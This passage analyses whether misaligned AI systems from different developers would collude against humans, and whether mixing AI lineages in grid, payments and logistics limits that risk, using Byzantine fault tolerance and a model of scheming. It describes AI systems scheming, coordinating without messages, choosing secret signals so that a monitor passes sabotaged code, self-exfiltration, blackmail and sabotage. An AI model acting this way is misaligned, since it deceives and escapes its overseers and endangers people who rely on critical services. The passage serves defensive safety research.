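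Drexler published his argument again in 2022, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, answered it. Yudkowsky imagined 20 systems, all far cleverer than the people who had set them against one another. He thought it arrogant to expect that people could get the systems to betray one another if all 20 would do better by cooperating. The systems might find a strategy nobody had foreseen. Each might also estimate how likely the others were to cooperate, and cooperate if the chance was high enough.

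AI systems with different goals might still collude. Suppose two systems each want to control the world's resources, for unrelated purposes, and people are about to switch both off. If one informs on the other and people then switch off both anyway, each gets nothing. If they join forces and toss a coin for the winner, each has a 50% chance of everything. Only systems with exactly opposite goals would gain nothing from this deal, because the other's victory would be as bad for each as its own would be good. Yudkowsky doubted that developers could build such a pair with current training methods.

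People could offer one AI system a better deal for informing on the others, as prosecutors do with criminals. Yudkowsky answered that the systems could predict one another's reasoning well enough to be reliable allies, while people couldn't predict the systems' reasoning. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* supports this by arguing that some ways of reasoning are better than others, so superintelligent systems would find them independently. Each could then predict the others by examining its own conclusions, and they could in effect strike a deal without exchanging a message. The post considers the situation that mixing lineages would create, in which several developers' systems are about equally capable and people try to play them off against each other.

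Drexler replied that Yudkowsky had reversed the burden of proof. Drexler had claimed that some arrangements of AI systems would prevent collusion, so showing that one arrangement would fail did not refute him. Dismissing the whole approach would take an argument that covered every arrangement. Christiano had noted in 2015 that the case for inevitable collusion rested on unstated assumptions, and in 2022 Drexler said he still hadn't seen them stated.

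That is a fair answer to the claim that collusion is inevitable, but a power company still has to know whether its own arrangement would prevent collusion. Drexler agreed that practical choices needed this kind of assessment. He also accepted that copies of one model might back up one another's lies, and that for some purposes designers should count any number of copies as a single source. He suggested denying copies a shared clock, so that they couldn't coordinate when they act, and rerunning some of their decisions from a saved state to see whether the decisions changed.

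Drexler's treatment of the worst case, in which isolated systems are clever enough to infer one another's existence, is less convincing. He argued that such systems would also infer that some of the others were judges and competitors built differently from themselves, and would conclude that collusion was too risky. But this assumes that they expect the judges to be honest. If every system expected the judges to join in, as it might in Christiano's picture of a revolt, the judges would not deter any of them.

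Another argument on Drexler's side is that if two AI systems could come to trust each other by inspecting each other's code or internal workings, people could use the same tools to inspect both. Making it easier for AI systems to verify one another's goals would probably make oversight easier too. The argument fails if the systems rely on similar reasoning and need no inspection, or if they are much better than people at using the tools.

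### Which systems each of them meant

Drexler was writing about superhuman systems that answer questions, keep no memory between jobs and receive only the information their designers allow. Yudkowsky had in mind general systems much smarter than any person and able to reason freely about one another. He found it plausible that developers could get weaker systems not to cooperate, but asked what anyone could then do with those systems to protect the world from stronger ones built six months later. Drexler answered that weaker systems could still do excellent engineering and planning, and could help people build strong defences before the stronger ones arrived.

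David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, agreed in part with both Drexler and Yudkowsky. He found Drexler's argument convincing for large, carefully designed groups of AI systems. But for two systems in an unrestricted contest, such as a debate in front of a human judge, he agreed with Yudkowsky and expected the chance of collusion to approach certainty as the systems became more superhuman. On that view, a bank that uses one model to check another may have a safeguard that works now, but it will become less reliable as the models improve.

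The agents that companies use in late 2026 are far from the minds Yudkowsky described, and he wouldn't expect all of them to cooperate flawlessly. But they also lack many of the restrictions Drexler relied on, because they remember, send messages and act. They may not need superhuman reasoning to cooperate. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* points out that developers now train agents to coordinate on coding jobs too large for any one of them, and argues that this will teach them to put the group first. If several developers do this, agents of different lineages could share the habit.

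### One, two or three lineages

Suppose that the chance of each lineage being disposed to defect is 10%, and that the three chances are independent. The 10% is for illustration only, since nobody knows the real figure. Then

- at least one of three lineages would defect in 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, of cases
- at least two would in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%
- all three would in 0.1³, or 0.1%

With a single lineage in every role, the probability of disaster is 10% in every case. Mixing therefore makes disaster almost three times as likely if one defecting lineage is enough to cause it, less than a third as likely if two are needed, and a hundredth as likely if all three are.

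Mixing lineages loses much of its benefit if they share a cause of misalignment. In the next table, each lineage's chance of misalignment is still 10%, but part of it comes from a cause that affects all three at once, as in the beta-factor model.

| Lineages that defect | Three, independent | Three, a tenth of the chance shared | Three, half of the chance shared | One lineage in every role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
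| At least one | 27.1% | 25.6% | 19.2% | 10% |
| At least two | 2.8% | 3.3% | 5.8% | 10% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

If half of each AI lineage's chance of defecting comes from a cause they all share, mixing lineages halves the risk of a total defection but does not make it remote. Adding a fourth and fifth lineage would barely help, as with suppliers that share a cause of failure.

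These figures cover only whether lineages are disposed to defect. Drexler and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether two lineages that both want to defect would manage to do it together. If Drexler is right, two disloyal lineages might still fail to coordinate, so the 2.8% is too high. If Yudkowsky is right about the systems in question, the 2.8% doesn't need to be lowered for this reason.

### Dispatch, payments and logistics

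A government might give grid dispatch to one lineage, payments to another and logistics to a third. If each lineage has an independent 10% chance of defecting, using three lineages instead of one lowers the chance of losing all three services together from 10% to 0.1%, but raises the chance of losing at least one from 10% to 27.1%. The average number of services lost stays at 0.3.

Using different AI lineages for different critical services is worthwhile if the surviving services can help the lost one. If payments stop for three days, shops can extend credit as long as lorries still bring food. If the freight system sends lorries to the wrong places, drivers can telephone the depots and buy fuel on the way. The case for mixing is weaker for the grid, because a long blackout would soon disable card terminals, fuel pumps and telephone masts too, and the lineage that runs grid dispatch has a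 10% chance of defecting whether or not other services use it. Mixing would still help with recovery, since a logistics system that had not defected could deliver diesel to the plants that restart the grid.

A single service could also be divided among lineages. In logistics, for example, each of three lineages could be used in a third of the depots. If one lineage defected, the other depots would have to supply its third of the country, which they could probably do for a while from stock. Two-thirds of the depots would stop only if two lineages defected, which has a 2.8% chance.

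The same division could be a serious mistake on the grid. If three lineages each ran ten of the 30 critical substations in the US study, any one of them might be able to cause a national blackout, depending on which ten it had, because losing nine could be enough. The chance that at least one lineage was disposed to try would be 27.1%, compared with 10% if a single lineage ran them all.

Lineages can also share each decision. A bank could require two independent lineages to approve every large payment. There is a 1% chance that both are disloyal and could steal money, and a 19% chance that at least one is disloyal and could block payments. The bank can tolerate blocked payments if staff are ready to release urgent ones by hand. A grid dispatcher can't safely do nothing, because demand keeps changing, so a majority vote among three lineages suits it better. There is a 2.8% chance that at least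 two of the three are disloyal, which would let them give a harmful order or prevent a necessary one.

### Traitors among the voters

If nobody is there to count a majority vote and the voters must agree by sending each other messages, three voters are not enough to withstand one traitor. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved this in the early 1980s and explained it through a story about Byzantine generals who must agree on whether to attack, although some of them may be disloyal. Computer scientists call a system that survives disloyal members Byzantine fault tolerant.

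Suppose three AI dispatchers have to agree on whether to close a line, and the first announces the decision. It tells the second "close" and the third "leave open". The second then tells the third that it heard "close". The third can't tell which of the other two is lying, because it would have received the same conflicting reports if the first had said "leave open" to both and the second had lied about it.

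A fourth dispatcher solves the problem. After the announcement, the other three tell one another what they heard, so each has three reports and follows the majority. If the announcer lied, the other three are loyal, so they all hold the same reports and reach the same decision. If one of the three is lying, the other two each have two true reports and one false one, so they follow the true ones.

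In general, a group needs 3f + 1 members to withstand f traitors. Because the traitors may stay silent, a group of n members has to decide after n − f answers. But the silent members may be loyal ones with slow connections, in which case f of the answers come from traitors. The n − 2f loyal answers must outnumber those, so n must be greater than 3f. Signed messages, which stop members from misreporting what others said, allow smaller groups if messages reliably arrive within a known time.

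Engineers who use this formula usually think of traitors as machines that an attacker has taken over one at a time. A group of 100 machines can withstand 33 traitors. If the 100 are AI agents from one lineage, a defection produces 100 traitors at once and the group has no protection. If they come from three lineages, at least one lineage has 34 or more members, which is too many. A group needs at least four lineages, each with less than a third of the members, to withstand one disloyal lineage, and at least seven to withstand two.

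| Independent lineages, equal in size | Disloyal lineages the group withstands | Chance of too many, at 10% each | Chance of too many, at 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 0 | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 5.2% | 0.06% |
| 7 | 2 | 2.6% | 0.003% |

Three lineages are the worst choice in the table, though a buyer with a vague idea of majority voting would probably pick three. Mixing also helps more when developers have already made each model fairly trustworthy. Four lineages cut a 10% risk roughly in half, but a 1% risk by a factor of about 17.

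Three lineages can be enough if each sends its vote to a fixed program that counts the votes and operates the switch. The voters then don't have to convince one another, and the system works as long as two of the three are loyal. If each lineage independently has a 10% chance of being disloyal, the chance of failure is 2.8%, close to what seven lineages achieve by messaging one another. The company has to make sure that no AI agent can alter the program, and should probably have people maintain it.

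### The mixed-deployment model

A 2026 mathematical model of "mixed deployment" treats the same problem without fixed thresholds. It concerns AI systems that scheme, meaning they pretend to be loyal while planning to take power. A developer can make each AI model less likely to scheme, or make takeover harder even if all of them do. A developer that uses several models can also make their scheming less correlated, or arrange the work so that a few schemers achieve little as long as some models are honest.

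The model starts with a base training process that produces schemers with probability p. Each deployed model then takes after the base, except that with a small probability ε it turns out the opposite way. With many models, the share that scheme is about 1 − ε if the base is bad and about ε if it is good. The danger is c times that share raised to the power k, where c is the chance of takeover if every model schemes. Hence

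chance of takeover = p × c × (1 − ε)ᵏ + (1 − p) × c × εᵏ

When k is above 1, a few schemers are much less dangerous than you would expect from their share. According to the model, some diversity always helps in this case, but adding more beyond a certain point does harm. When k is below 1, a few schemers can do most of the damage. When k is exactly 1, diversity helps only if the base is more likely than not to scheme.

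Part of this result comes from the way the formula adds diversity. Each AI model's own chance of scheming is p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, which changes with ε. With p at 10%, it rises to 14% when ε is 5% and to 18% when ε is 10%. The formula therefore mixes the benefit of independence with the harm of using less trustworthy models. The last column below isolates the benefit by lowering p as ε rises, so that each model's chance stays at 10%. The table uses c = 1 and k = 2.

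| ε | Each model's chance of scheming, as the formula stands | Chance of takeover, as the formula stands | Chance of takeover, with each model held at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% | 9.25% | 5.25% |
| 10% | 18% | 9% | 1% |

At an ε of 10%, in the last column, the models are fully independent, and takeover is ten times less likely than with one shared disposition. The original formula gives a reduction of only a tenth, and no reduction at an ε of 20%. With each model's chance held fixed, more independence always helps when k is above 1, makes no difference when k is 1, and always hurts when k is below 1. For example, if k were 0.5, full independence would raise the chance of takeover from 10% to about 32%.

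The last column describes a company that adds a second model as trustworthy as its first. The original formula comes closer to describing a company that adds an inferior model, or a developer that deliberately uses a weaker safety method because it fails differently. All of them would do better to estimate each model's trustworthiness separately from how closely the models' failures are connected.

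The value of k matters more than anything else here, and nobody has measured it. The argument for a high k is that one honest model could report a conspiracy, point out a hidden flaw in a program, reveal abilities that the others conceal, or save evidence before they delete it. Even if each side accused the other of lying, people would learn that at least one of them was. The argument for a low k is that one schemer could copy itself out of the company, blackmail somebody, corrupt later models' training data, or ruin research by sabotaging a small part of it.

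The case for mixed deployment assumes that the honest models' advantages are greater. Whether they are depends heavily on honest models speaking up, and in July none of the few agents that considered alerting a person did so. It also depends on the type of work. One honest checker with time to read a program can expose a flaw in it, but a checker that notices a bad switching order after the breakers have opened can only help with the investigation.

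### How separate the lineages are

All of these calculations hold only if the lineages are at least partly independent. Developers train on some of the same public text, which could correlate their models' plans as well as their errors. Models trained on the same stories and forecasts about AI revolts might learn the same ideas about what would signal the start of one.

Developers also train models on one another's outputs, a practice called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller versions of its R1 model, which it had made by training base models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's answers. An operator who used one of the Meta-based versions alongside Meta's own model would be using two brands with a shared lineage.

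The methods that developers use to make models safe are another link. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven such methods with seven conditions under which a method might fail. Three of the methods are cheap and easy to add to current training. Developers can reward answers that human raters prefer, let another AI model do the rating, or train a strong model on the judgments of a weaker one. Dung and Mai concluded that all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

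- AI abilities jump suddenly or go far beyond human level
- models learn early in training to pretend to be loyal
- training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave generally
- judging an answer is about as hard as producing it
- good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations

The two methods that use AI feedback are also vulnerable to collusion between AI systems, so two developers who have never exchanged data could both end up with a disloyal model for the same reason.

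Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments, but it suggests that a buyer should ask how a developer trained a model to be safe as well as who built it. Dung and Mai found that combining two of the less common methods would cover almost every condition on their list. One trains models by having them debate in front of a human judge, and the other finds and changes the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a large commercial model.

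In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the same base model on those lists, which never mentioned animals, and it named the owl as its favourite animal far more often. A tendency to give harmful answers passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

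The trait generally didn't pass between models with different base models, which supports mixing lineages. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which apparently started from the same initial weights. A disloyal model that wrote training data for its successors might therefore pass on its disloyalty through text that no filter would catch. An operator that replaced it with a newer model from the same family could have the same problem.

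This finding counts against the cheapest form of mixed deployment. Training several models from scratch is extremely expensive, so the 2026 modeling paper recommends starting from one base model and varying the later stages of training, for example by giving each version different principles or a different personality. These versions may well have some different faults, but they would share whatever the base model had learned, and hidden traits could pass between them if they trained on one another's outputs.

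### Tests of cooperation between models

Direct evidence on whether rival developers' models would conspire is scarce, and most of the relevant experiments use copies of one model. In *Subversion via Focal Points* (2025), Olli Järviniemi asked two instances of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to cooperate on sabotage. One wrote instructions for a program-writing model, and the other wrote instructions for the monitor that would check its work. The goal was for the monitor to pass the writer's sabotaged program but catch all the others. Because the two instances couldn't communicate, each had to guess what secret signal the other would choose. They seldom chose the same one, though they sometimes succeeded with signals that weren't obvious.

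This supports Drexler's view that restricted communication hinders collusion, even between copies. The July agents, which had a message board, were cooperating within hours. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was old by 2026, and a more capable model might be much better at guessing. Pairs of models from different developers might do worse than pairs of copies, or about as well if they think of the same obvious signals.

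Developers could find out by running the same test with pairs of models from one lineage and pairs from two. If mixed pairs succeeded much less often, an operator would have a reason to mix lineages even if each lineage was equally likely to be disloyal. The test would measure whether models can conspire when told to, but not whether they would do so without being told. Developers would also need to recheck a low success rate with every new generation.

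In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each evaluated the other's models for signs of misalignment. A more ambitious version would have each company's model regularly check the other company's most sensitive code for hidden flaws. The companies would need a way to do this without revealing their secrets to a competitor, perhaps by running the checks on servers that a third party controlled.

### What mixing costs

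Running three models on every decision roughly triples the computing bill. An operator can save money by using one model at a time and switching to another only when the first fails or gives an answer that nobody can verify. The replacement should be the model least related to the one that failed. Switching takes time, so this approach can work for a bank reviewing a loan but may be too slow for a grid dispatcher.

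Each supplier also needs access to the operator's data, so three companies rather than one would hold diagrams of the grid, making a leak more likely. Staff would have to learn three systems, and Schneier argued about operating systems that a company may have to choose between running one well and running several badly.

An operator may also have to accept worse models. Suppose the best lineage has a 1% chance of being disloyal and the next two have 10% each. In a majority vote among the three, the chance that at least two are disloyal is about 1.2%, slightly higher than the 1% risk of relying on the best one alone. If any one of them could cause a disaster on its own, the risk would rise from 1% to about 20%.

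The operator can get much more from the two weaker models by using them only to check the best model's work. A checker that can call a person but can't open a breaker or move money adds little danger apart from false alarms. Assuming a loyal checker would recognise the harm, a harmful order could pass unnoticed only if all three lineages were disloyal. The chance of that would be 1 in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1) if they were independent. People would also need time to act on a warning. For fast decisions, the operator would have to program limits in advance and have the checkers review the orders afterwards.

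Finding enough independent lineages could be the hardest part. A government that wanted seven of them to agree on grid decisions might easily find seven brands, but fewer base models and very few distinct safety methods. Competition pushes developers towards the cheapest and most commercially effective methods. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could afford methods that companies avoid. One proposal is "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but pursue no goals, and could serve as a check on agents. It would probably be less capable than commercial models for the foreseeable future. That would rule it out for running a grid, but it might be good enough to judge whether a proposed switching order was safe.
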